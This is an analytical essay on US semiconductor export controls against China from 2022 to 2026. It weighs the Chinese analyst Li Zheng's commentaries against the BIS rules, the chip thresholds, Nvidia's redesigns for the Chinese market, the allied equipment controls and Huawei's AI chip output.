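# Li Zheng on US semiconductor export controls and Chinese AI

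## Li Zheng and the US chip rules of 2022 and 2023

Li Zheng is a Chinese specialist on the United States who writes about American export controls on semiconductors. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. Li works in Beijing at the Institute of American Studies, part of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). According to bylines, Li was an associate research fellow there in July 2022, assistant to the institute's director by December 2023 and deputy director by February 2026. Li's commentaries on chips are best read as the work of someone who studies Washington. Li has also written for the website China-US Focus about the risks of artificial intelligence, the science agreement between the two countries, climate migration and the quarrel between Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

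Li's core thinking on the subject is in four short pieces from July 2022 (three months before the main US rule), December 2023, January 2025 and February 2026.

CICIR is a large foreign affairs research institute that is not independent of the Chinese state. In 2011 the Open Source Center, a US intelligence body that analysed foreign media, profiled it as an affiliate of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The political scientist David Shambaugh had described the same tie in a 2002 survey of Chinese think tanks in *The China Quarterly*. Among the outlets for Li's commentary, Global Times, whose Chinese edition is Huanqiu, belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper. China-US Focus, which addresses American readers, is a project of the China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong body that the territory's former chief executive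 Tung Chee-hwa helped to found. Li's commentary is therefore good evidence of what a well-connected institute is willing to argue in public, at home and abroad, but weaker evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe. These ties don't make Li's arguments wrong, but the factual claims need checking against other sources.

### Why AI depends on a few chips and machines

Training a large AI model mostly means multiplying two numbers and adding a third, repeated an enormous number of times. AI chips do thousands of these calculations at once. No single chip is fast enough to train a large model, so developers connect many of them, which makes the speed of the links between chips matter as well as the speed of each chip.

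In 2022 most AI chips in China came from one American designer, Nvidia. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Nvidia held this share partly because programmers had built their work on CUDA, its programming platform, and customers who left had to solve again many problems that CUDA already solved.

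To make a chip, factories coat a thin wafer of silicon, project a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, etch the pattern to form transistors, and repeat. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a 2023 note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that the process takes thousands of steps over as long as two months and that a single machine can cost more than 100 million dollars. Only a handful of firms in the world supply the design software, machines or factories for the most advanced chips.

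The United States made about 12 percent of the world's chips at the time, and none of the most advanced. Its leverage came from chip designs, the software engineers use to create them, and machines that every advanced factory needed. China was well behind in manufacturing. Chipmakers label each generation of process with a length in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, reached mass production at 14 nanometres in 2022, eight years after Intel.

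### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, used this leverage in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It released the rule on 7 October 2022 and brought it into force in three stages: the equipment controls the same day, the limits on American personnel on 12 October, and the limits on AI chips, with their extension to foreign-made goods, on 21 October.

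BIS required a licence to export an AI chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip doing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800, as does one doing 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The link-speed condition was meant to exempt chips for games consoles and other stand-alone machines, which can be powerful but do not need to work in large groups. BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant a ban.

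The controls on chipmaking equipment worked in layers. BIS listed eleven kinds of deposition machine, which lay down films of metal such as cobalt or tungsten, and required a licence to send any of them to China. It then controlled by destination. Anything at all under US export law needed a licence if the seller knew it would help to develop or make chips at a Chinese factory producing any of the following:

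- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced chips use;
- NAND flash, the memory that stores files, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below.

Sellers who did not know what a factory made also needed a licence, though for a narrower range of goods. Another clause covered parts for building chipmaking equipment in China, to stop Chinese firms from replacing the machines they had lost access to. BIS made some allowance for foreign-owned plants in China by judging their applications case by case. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix soon had one-year licences.

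Advanced chipmaking machines need constant servicing by their makers, so the ban on support by US persons had quick effects. Without a licence, American companies, citizens and permanent residents could no longer ship, help to ship or service equipment for the advanced factories, even equipment with nothing American in it. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* (2022) reports that the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. At least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms were US citizens and had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

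The foreign direct product rule extended these controls to goods made outside the US. Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip above the thresholds and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. Although no American is party to the sale, US law treats the chip as a product of US technology because the company designed it with American software and TSMC makes it on American machines. TSMC needs a US licence if it knows the chip is going to China. BIS had used a rule of this kind against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2020. In 2022 it applied the same approach to a whole class of chips, to goods for Chinese supercomputers, and to 28 named Chinese organisations.

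### The A100, the A800 and the October 2023 revision

Nvidia's A100 shows how the thresholds worked, and how they failed. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

That is just over 4,800. The A100's links run at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit, so the chip met both conditions and needed a licence.

Nvidia responded with the A800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The computing score stayed at 4,992, but a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, and the link speed was now below the threshold of 600. The same cut turned the newer H100 into the H800, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek later used. For about a year, Chinese buyers could legally purchase nearly all the computing power that the rule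 was meant to keep from them, though the chips worked together less well.

BIS closed the gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it issued on 17 October 2023 and brought into force on 17 November. It had learned, it wrote, that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The revision dropped the link-speed condition altogether and put two measures in its place. Total processing performance is the old computing score with a tidier definition:

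total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add sums per second) × (bit length)

The 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Performance density is that total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with non-planar transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security combined them in two tiers for chips that companies design or market for data centres:

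| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Prior notice to BIS | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Prior notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A seller could ship lower-tier chips to China if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. Most gaming chips stayed outside the controls.

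Now run the A800 through the new tests. It does 156 trillion multiply-and-add sums a second at 16 bits, on about 826 square millimetres of silicon:

2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

The A800 exceeds both thresholds, and the H800, with more than three times its computing rate, exceeds them by a wide margin. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the new density threshold with capturing the two chips. Both chips do exceed that threshold, but the explanation is a little misleading, because total performance alone was enough to capture them once link speed no longer mattered.

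The density test prevents a different workaround, which is splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. A chip with half the silicon and half the computing power of an A800 would have a total score of 2,496, well under 4,800, and a buyer could match an A800 by purchasing two. But its density would still be 6.04, so it would need a licence. To avoid the density test, a designer has to spread the same computing power over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive and less efficient. A chip with a total score of 4,000 would need more than 2,500 square millimetres of silicon, about three times as much as an A800, to avoid even the notice requirement.

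Within weeks, in November 2023, Nvidia announced the H20, a chip for China that fell just under the new thresholds. Its reported 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives a total performance of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. With a chip area of roughly 814 square millimetres, its performance density is about 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. The H20 was much weaker than the H800 for training, but its fast memory suited it to inference, which is running models that are already trained.

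The revision also extended the licence requirement to more countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion, because it had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), dealt with equipment. Its main changes, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, were controls on more types of machine, more precise limits on US persons, and licence requirements for 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

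### How an Entity List entry works

Thresholds apply to goods, whereas the Entity List, kept by BIS, names foreign companies and bodies that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury, decides who is on it. To list an organisation, the committee needs "specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable cause to believe that the organisation has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so. It adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

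In December 2022, BIS added 36 entities to the Entity List, including Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of NAND flash. The October rule had already cut off supplies for factories making NAND of 128 layers or more. The listing went further by requiring a licence for any item covered by US export law, even if Yangtze Memory wanted it for older products.

Cambricon, which designs AI chips but has no factory, joined the list at the same time. CSIS had found its absence in October surprising, since its customers included companies that supplied supercomputers to the Chinese military. The listing affects such a firm mainly through the foreign direct product rule. BIS marks certain entries with a footnote that extends the licence requirement to products made abroad with US technology. A factory in Taiwan that relies on American tools needs a licence to make any chip for those companies,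 even one below the performance thresholds.

In October 2023 BIS put 13 more Chinese entities under that stricter form of listing, according to Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*. They included Biren and Moore Threads, two young designers of AI and graphics chips, and their affiliates. The revised thresholds had just taken Nvidia's A800 and H800 off the Chinese market, and Biren and Moore Threads were among the companies that might have supplied replacements.

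Restricting companies by name misses any that are not listed. The Congressional Research Service points to Honor, the phone business that Huawei sold in 2020 and that BIS never listed, and to Changxin Memory Technologies, China's main DRAM maker, which was still unlisted in September 2025 and could buy American equipment.

### What Washington said it wanted

BIS gave a military reason for the rules. In the 2022 rule it wrote of "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization", citing nuclear weapons development and intelligence gathering. It also cited surveillance that violates human rights. A year later it put more weight on AI models, which it said could help with target recognition, battlefield decisions and cyberattacks. It also wrote that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade".

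Senior officials described the aim more broadly. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called the rules a defensive strategy "to prevent China from getting to the next step."

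Keeping weapons technology from an army and keeping a country as far behind as possible are different goals. The official account links them through military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology at the military's disposal. In BIS's view, this policy makes it hard to tell a civilian buyer from a military one. A 2015 case supports this view. The Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, but the university bought them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them. This is a fair argument that buyers can evade narrow controls, but neither it nor the rules establish how large a lead national security requires. Officials acknowledged in October 2022 that controls imposed by the United States alone would, as CSIS quotes them, "lose effectiveness over time if other countries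 don't join us".

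## 2022 to mid-2023: whether US allies would join

Li wrote about US allies in July 2022, three months before the October rule. Congress was then working on the CHIPS bill, which offered about 52 billion dollars in subsidies, plus a tax credit, to companies that built chip factories in the United States. In *芯片法案难圆美国芯片梦* ("The CHIPS bill will struggle to deliver America's chip dream"), Li (2022) treated the bill as both an industrial policy and a bargaining tool. Li argued that Washington could use subsidies and market access to draw South Korea, Japan and Taiwan into Chip 4, the chip grouping it had proposed that spring, and turn them into an American "backyard" in semiconductors.

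Li thought this would fail. The article calls the bill and Chip 4 wishful thinking and says that threats and inducements still had fairly limited effect on other countries' governments and companies. It does not mention export controls, chipmaking equipment or the Netherlands, so the events of 2023 are only an indirect test of its prediction.

### What Li thought Washington had underestimated

Li first argued that an industry is hard to move. Li wrote that American market analysts expected the money to cover little more than new plants for Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Some important smaller suppliers would get nothing and stay where they were. The United States was also short of the skilled people, logistics and energy that chipmaking needs.

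President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, with 52.7 billion dollars of funding. Li is right that this subsidy could not buy a supply chain. Zhao Minghao, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives figures that allow a rough check in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* ("US Chip Containment against China from a Geo-Technological Perspective", 2023). A factory for chips at 5 nanometres or below costs 15 to 20 billion dollars, so the whole sum would pay for about three. But the government planned to cover only 5 to 15 percent of a company's capital spending, or 1 to 3 billion dollars for a 20-billion-dollar plant, and hoped to attract 200 to 400 billion dollars of private money. Whether companies would put up the rest mattered more, and they faced real obstacles. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said a factory would cost 50 percent more in the United States than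 in Taiwan.

The second point was about mutual dependence. Li wrote that some advanced chips go through more than 1,000 steps and over 70 instances of cross-border cooperation. Intel, Samsung and TSMC compete fiercely, but in Li's account thin margins and tight cash flow push chipmakers to spread their plants and partnerships over several countries. TSMC is one of the most profitable manufacturers in the world, so the claim about thin margins fits it poorly. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim, because any company with factories and customers in China has reason to keep both.

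Li also saw a risk that new technology would overturn the industry. By Li's account, this happens about every 20 years, and Samsung and TSMC were the main winners last time. With chipmaking close to its physical limits and quantum technology advancing, the United States might be spending on capacity that would soon be obsolete. This is the most speculative part of the article, and the risk applies to China too. In a letter Zhao cites, two members of Biden's cabinet put Chinese investment in chips since 2014 at 150 billion dollars.

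Li therefore concluded that subsidies and Chip 4 could not win back control of the industry. Subsidies could move some factories but not the network around them, and a group of governments could not remove their companies' interest in China. Two months earlier, in *美国调整科技遏华策略值得关注* ("America's adjusted strategy for containing Chinese technology deserves attention"), Li (2022) had similarly argued that decoupling in technology generally was impossible unless Washington found a substitute for China. Li also reported that the Biden administration was looking for one by helping partner countries take over Chinese production.

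Li's advice to China followed from this diagnosis. Governments had poured money into chips during the pandemic, parts of the industry already showed signs of overcapacity, and the American subsidies might make things worse for weaker firms. China should keep down the cost of self-reliance, set goals it could reach in stages, and concentrate on filling its most important gaps. It should also prepare early in next-generation semiconductors and quantum computing. Li also advised China to stay open to foreign partners and try to rise within the global supply chain, though this works only if the partners' governments allow it.

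### Reluctance in 2022

At first, events supported Li's view. Chip 4 required a lot of its members. As Zhao describes the plan, they would agree on principles for export controls, investment screening and trade secrets, and share data on stocks and deliveries to warn of shortages early. South Korea had the most obvious reason to hesitate. It sold 60 percent of its semiconductor products to mainland China, according to an analyst in *Beijing Review* (2022), a Chinese state magazine. Zheng, Guo and Xing (2022), in *How to Deal with the U.S.-led Chip Quadruple Alliance (CHIP4)?*, found that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were not keen to join and that each had its own agenda. They advised Beijing to keep its market open and be patient, much as Li had.

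The October rule met a similar reception. Beijing Review has an interest in reporting American setbacks, but it quoted Jimmy Goodrich of the US Semiconductor Industry Association, who spoke of "a sense of disappointment" in Washington that allies were not on board when the rule came out. In November the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would not simply copy American measures.

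### The January 2023 agreement

By late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan had agreed with the United States to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding", and the three governments published no text, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation.

According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, one of Washington's aims was to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from supplying replacements for the American machines that China could no longer buy. Competing with American firms on those machines had not been worth the research cost, but the absence of American firms from the Chinese market might have changed that. CSIS thought China would need decades to replace the machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

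The other aim concerned lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. In 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government had refused to license its export to China since 2019. The next best is the immersion machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers can use it to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. According to ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce*, a 7-nanometre chip needs three or four exposures for its few most critical layers. SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips this way, without extreme ultraviolet machines.

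Existing international controls did not reach immersion machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which the Netherlands, Japan, the United States and other countries keep a common control list, covers lithography machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or with a smallest printable feature of 45 nanometres or less. The list calculates that feature from the wavelength and the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus:

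smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

An advanced immersion machine has a wavelength of exactly 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.35:

0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50

Immersion lithography machines fall outside both the wavelength and resolution tests in the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, and the resolution formula ignores repeated exposures. Changing the list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, so the Dutch and Japanese governments had to write their own rules.

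### What the 2023 rules covered and left out

Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 kinds of equipment. SPRI (2023), a South Korean research institute, counts eleven for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and testing. Zhao thought the rule might affect China's production of low-end and mid-range chips as well as advanced ones.

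The Dutch rule, which took effect on 1 September, was narrower and covered the most advanced deposition and immersion machines. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that Schreinemacher had promised controls "as precise as possible". ASML said it could still supply customers who made chips with mature processes. The licence requirement began with ASML's NXT:2000i and did not cover older immersion machines or the simpler deep ultraviolet machines that work without water.

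Neither rule named China or banned exports outright. TMTPost's *ASML* (2023) reports that the Dutch government gave ASML licences to keep shipping the controlled models to China until the end of the year, and that the company expected to get essentially none after that. Chinese factories thus had most of a year after the agreement before it seriously affected them. The government did tighten its position slightly early. According to TrendForce's *ASML Reports Partial Revocation of Export Licenses for DUV Equipment* (2024), ASML announced on 1 January 2024 that the government had partly revoked a 2023 licence for two newer models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

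### Why the two governments agreed

The Dutch government said it wanted to keep the machines from military uses, including weapons of mass destruction, and to avoid long-term strategic dependence. Nordin (2023) adds in *EU-U.S. Convergence on China Chip Sanctions* that the Dutch security services had already described China as a threat to the Netherlands' economic security. Japan also cited military use, and its trade minister said sales for certified civilian purposes would continue.

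American pressure also played a part. ASML's main exports to China contained little American technology and so fell outside US rules, but Nordin reports that US officials hinted they could extend those rules to products with any American component. The United States had also imposed its own controls first, partly, according to CSIS, to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made European governments friendlier towards the United States and more wary of China.

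The rule's narrow terms made agreement easier. Chinese customers brought in about 15 percent of ASML's revenue in 2021, but ASML expected the rule to have no fundamental effect on its 2023 revenue.

Observers disagree about how much of this was coercion. *Europejski front starcia o chipy* ("The European front in the battle over chips"; Uznańska, 2023), from a Polish state-funded institute, presents the Netherlands as Europe's leader in the technology conflict with China. Chen Jing's commentary *美对华科技制裁给自己挖了三个“大坑”* ("US technology sanctions on China have dug three big pits for America"), on the Huanqiu website, which also carries Li's articles, says that Washington forced the Dutch and Japanese governments to act. The public record is consistent with a mixture of the two, in which Dutch security worries made American pressure easier to accept.

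### A few machines and a whole industry

Li was writing about subsidies and Chip 4 in July 2022, so the agreement does not refute those claims. It does count heavily against the broader idea that companies' ties to China would keep allied governments from acting, since two governments accepted commercial losses and Chinese displeasure within four months of the October rule. Chen, a critic of the American measures, wrote that the CHIPS Act and the Dutch and Japanese rules had shaken the industry more than later US limits on investment.

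Li's second point helps to explain why. A supply chain with 1,000 steps in many countries is very hard to rebuild in one place, which supports Li's doubts about the CHIPS Act. But if only a couple of countries can supply the machine for one essential step, their governments can interrupt the whole chain. Washington needed only two more governments to help deny China certain tools, while regaining control of chipmaking required dozens of industries to move. Fuller (2023) reports in *Tech War or Phony War?* that by November 2023 China had made little progress in replacing critical American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. Fuller also found that loose American licensing had reduced the controls' effect, so the allies were not the only source of gaps.

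In March 2022, writing about the sanctions on Russia, Li (2022) had already observed in *美国“科技软实力”武器化潜藏风险* ("Hidden risks in America's weaponisation of its technological soft power") that globalisation had allowed the United States to compel and mobilise more participants, and so to close gaps in the sanctions. The July article does not explain why chips and China would be different. The obvious reason is that China's market is much larger than Russia's. In 2023 this gained China time and a narrower Dutch rule, but no exemption.

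Zhao, writing after the Dutch and Japanese rules, gives the alliance more weight than Li did. Zhao describes a network of overlapping arrangements that also includes India and Southeast Asia, and acknowledges that some allies had followed the American restrictions. Zhao still expects strain. American subsidies had prompted France, Germany and South Korea to offer their own, so partners were competing for the same factories. American firms also complained. Nvidia's finance chief warned of permanently losing the chance to compete in China, which provided 20 to 25 percent of the relevant revenue. These conflicts were real, but complaints don't reliably predict what governments will do. Schreinemacher, whose objections of November 2022 Zhao quotes, announced the Dutch controls four months later.

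Li's doubts may prove more accurate over a longer period. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the body through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc. CoCom's control lists grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The Dutch and Japanese rules were only months old at the end of 2023, too recent to show whether the same would happen to them.

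Searches in Chinese and English found no comment by Li between October 2022 and November 2023 on the October 2022 rule or the Dutch and Japanese measures.

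## December 2023: Li's case that the chip contest had become a long stalemate

At the end of December 2023, Li published a short commentary, *美国对华“芯片战”或进入长期相持状态* ("America's 'chip war' against China may be entering a long stalemate"), which treats the US measures up to then as the first round of a longer fight. Li (2023) tries to work out the logic of American policy to predict its next steps. Three events that month prompted the commentary: Gina Raimondo promised the strongest possible action in response to Chinese advances in chipmaking, the Commerce Department announced a survey of how far American industry depends on Chinese mature chips (the older kinds used in cars, appliances and machines), and President Biden signed the annual defence act.

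Li mentions artificial intelligence only in a list of industries that some people expect chips to affect, and makes no forecast about it, including how Chinese models would fare. Readers can still use the later record of Chinese AI to test the idea of a stalemate.

### Was Washington holding back?

Li first argues that chips are an important part of America's technology contest with China but not its core target. Li says Washington had moved step by step on chips, with long transition periods and exemptions, but had cut ties with China across the board in investment and frontier technology. From this difference, Li infers that the Biden administration saw a contest between whole systems and did not want to bear the consequences of drastic steps in this one industry.

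The dates don't fit this claim well. The October 2022 rule was fully in force two weeks after its release, and the 2023 revision took a month. There were exemptions, but they mostly helped foreign companies with factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix had one-year licences at first, then received open-ended permission in October 2023. SMIC and Yangtze Memory got nothing similar. The limits on investment were slower to take effect than the chip rules, not faster. Biden signed an order limiting American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI in August 2023, and it took effect only in January 2025.

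Li's argument is stronger on how officials applied the earlier controls. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the Commerce Department approved 188 licences worth nearly 42 billion dollars for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, although it added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. The listing created a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Almost no machine meets that test, since factories can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment from one generation to the next. Suppliers pointed this out in their applications, which officials often approved.

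Gregory Allen of CSIS read the October 2022 rule very differently, as the start of a policy of strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". His case rests on how the parts of the rule fit together. A ban on Nvidia's best chips alone would have handed the Chinese market to Chinese designers, who could then have grown into rivals. So Washington also restricted the software needed to design substitutes, the machines needed to make them, and the parts needed to build such machines in China. Each restriction blocks a way around the one before it. Washington would hardly have gone to this trouble if chips were only a secondary interest.

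Allen and Li agree in part. Allen also wrote that Washington was using its power on a limited set of targets, and was not trying to cause a recession as it had in Russia. He saw chips as a means of reaching the real object, AI, which is close to a view Li mentions and sets aside, that chips are the "fulcrum" of the whole contest. But Allen is more convincing on whether Washington was holding back. The text of the rules and Jake Sullivan's call for as large a lead as possible both point to an ambitious aim. Loose licensing and slow coordination with allies explain much of the mildness that Li saw.

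### The pacing challenge

Li argues that political pressure forces the US administration to act, though it would prefer not to overreact. American newspapers treat chips as the test of whether the whole China policy is working, and some members of the policy elite respond to each Chinese advance by demanding that the government close loopholes. Li says the administration has borrowed the US military's "pacing challenge" approach, in which China's progress sets America's pace. Each Chinese breakthrough would bring a matching American measure, meant to make the next breakthrough more expensive.

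Allen had instead expected the administration to leave its performance thresholds where they were, so that China would fall further behind each year as chips elsewhere improved. A pacing policy requires Washington to keep watching developments and writing rules, whereas a fixed threshold would mostly need enforcement.

By December 2023 Li's account of a long stalemate looked closer to the truth, but the main example doesn't fit it well. Li describes the October 2023 revision as a reply to American companies that had customised chips to get around the controls. That makes it a response to Nvidia's engineers, who designed the A800 and H800, rather than to China's. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also quotes Raimondo warning Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the limits to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

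A better example came in December 2024, when Washington restricted the sale to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. AI chips need HBM, and Huawei was using foreign HBM in its own. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists that round of tightening and another in March 2025, when the Trump administration blacklisted dozens more Chinese organisations. Li's model does not predict the later decisions to let Nvidia sell H20 and H200 chips to China, which loosened the controls.

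The HBM case also shows a weakness in pacing that Li doesn't discuss. A government that waits for its rival to advance gives the rival time to prepare. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the restriction took effect, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

### Replacing Chinese chips without hurting American industry

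Li also thought Washington wanted to be able to do without Chinese chips in an emergency, but would put the resilience of its own industry first. The pandemic shortage had shown that chip supply was fragile. American manufacturers still needed Chinese parts, and American chip companies needed Chinese customers to pay for their growth at home. Li therefore expected Washington to concentrate on replacing Chinese chips in defence and other sensitive fields and leave the rest mostly alone.

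Li cites section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024, which Biden signed on 22 December 2023, as evidence that pressure was rising. The section actually belongs to the act for fiscal year 2023, which Biden signed a year earlier, so it can't show that pressure was rising in late 2023. Starting in December 2027, it bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, Yangtze Memory or Changxin Memory. This covers civilian agencies as well as the defence suppliers Li mentions. But the five-year delay fits Li's larger point, because a government that cared only about removing Chinese chips would not have waited so long.

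The dependence Li describes was also real. Allen reported that China's share of world chipmaking capacity grew from 9 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2021, overwhelmingly in older types of chips, and that shortages of even simple chips had done serious economic damage. But the dependence was unequal. An October 2026 study in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

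### What the Mate 60 showed

Li concludes that China's technical progress is gradually leading Washington to accept that neither side will win soon. The Chinese term for this stalemate is *xiangchi*, which Mao Zedong used in his 1938 lectures on protracted war for the middle stage, when the stronger side can no longer advance and the weaker side gathers strength for a counterattack. Li does not mention Mao, but many Chinese readers would know the term.

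The essay gives few details of the progress itself. Li was most likely referring to the Mate 60 Pro, though the essay does not name it. Huawei launched the phone, which had a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, on 29 August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China. Chinese state media declared that American sanctions had failed.

The phone did show that the controls had missed one of their aims. CSIS notes that the October 2022 rule was meant to push Chinese factories back to technology older than 14 nanometres, and that SMIC had moved forward instead. The phone also brought Huawei back into a business it had nearly lost. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019 but at the start of 2023 hoped to sell only 30 million that year. Its designers had clearly kept their skills, since they had put a 5G modem on the same chip as the processor, which Apple did not expect to do for another three years.

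But the phone did not show that China could make such chips by itself. SMIC relied on American machines and parts, and Huawei had probably used pirated American design software. Industry sources told CSIS that China's equipment makers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre factory needs. The phone was also not a clean test of the 2022 rule, because SMIC had been working on this process since early 2020 and had bought much of its equipment before the rule existed.

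Volume was another matter. CSIS's sources put SMIC's capacity for its two most advanced generations at 35,000 wafers a month, with about a third of it on 7 nanometres, and its yield, the share of chips that work, at roughly 50 percent. With 550 phone chips to a wafer, that gives:

35,000 ÷ 3 × 12 × 550 × 0.5 ≈ 38 million chips a year

Huawei expected to sell 60 million of these phones in 2024, so even its phone business needed SMIC to expand or waste fewer chips. TSMC had reached a 76 percent yield on its own early 7-nanometre chips in 2017.

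AI chips are harder still, because they are much larger. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to catch one. If a chip of area A₁ has a yield of Y₁, a chip of area A₂ from the same process has a yield of roughly:

Y₂ = Y₁ ^ (A₂ ÷ A₁)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, a chip of 800 square millimetres, about as large as a single piece of silicon can be, would have a yield of:

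0.70 ^ (800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

A factory that can make good phone chips may therefore still throw away seven out of eight large AI processors.

### Chinese AI chips in 2026

Huawei has since become China's leading maker of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in numbers. Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Measured in H100s, Huawei's output for 2026 is worth about 880,000 chips and Nvidia's about 23 million:

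0.88 ÷ 23 ≈ 3.8 percent

Memory holds Huawei back the most, as Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips suggests:

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Even so, fewer than one in six of the chips has Chinese-made HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but by then the weakness of each chip will matter more. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC will probably not get beyond a 5-nanometre-class process this decade.

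Huawei's actions also suggest a shortage. It has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight component supplies (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). At its September 2026 conference, it brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

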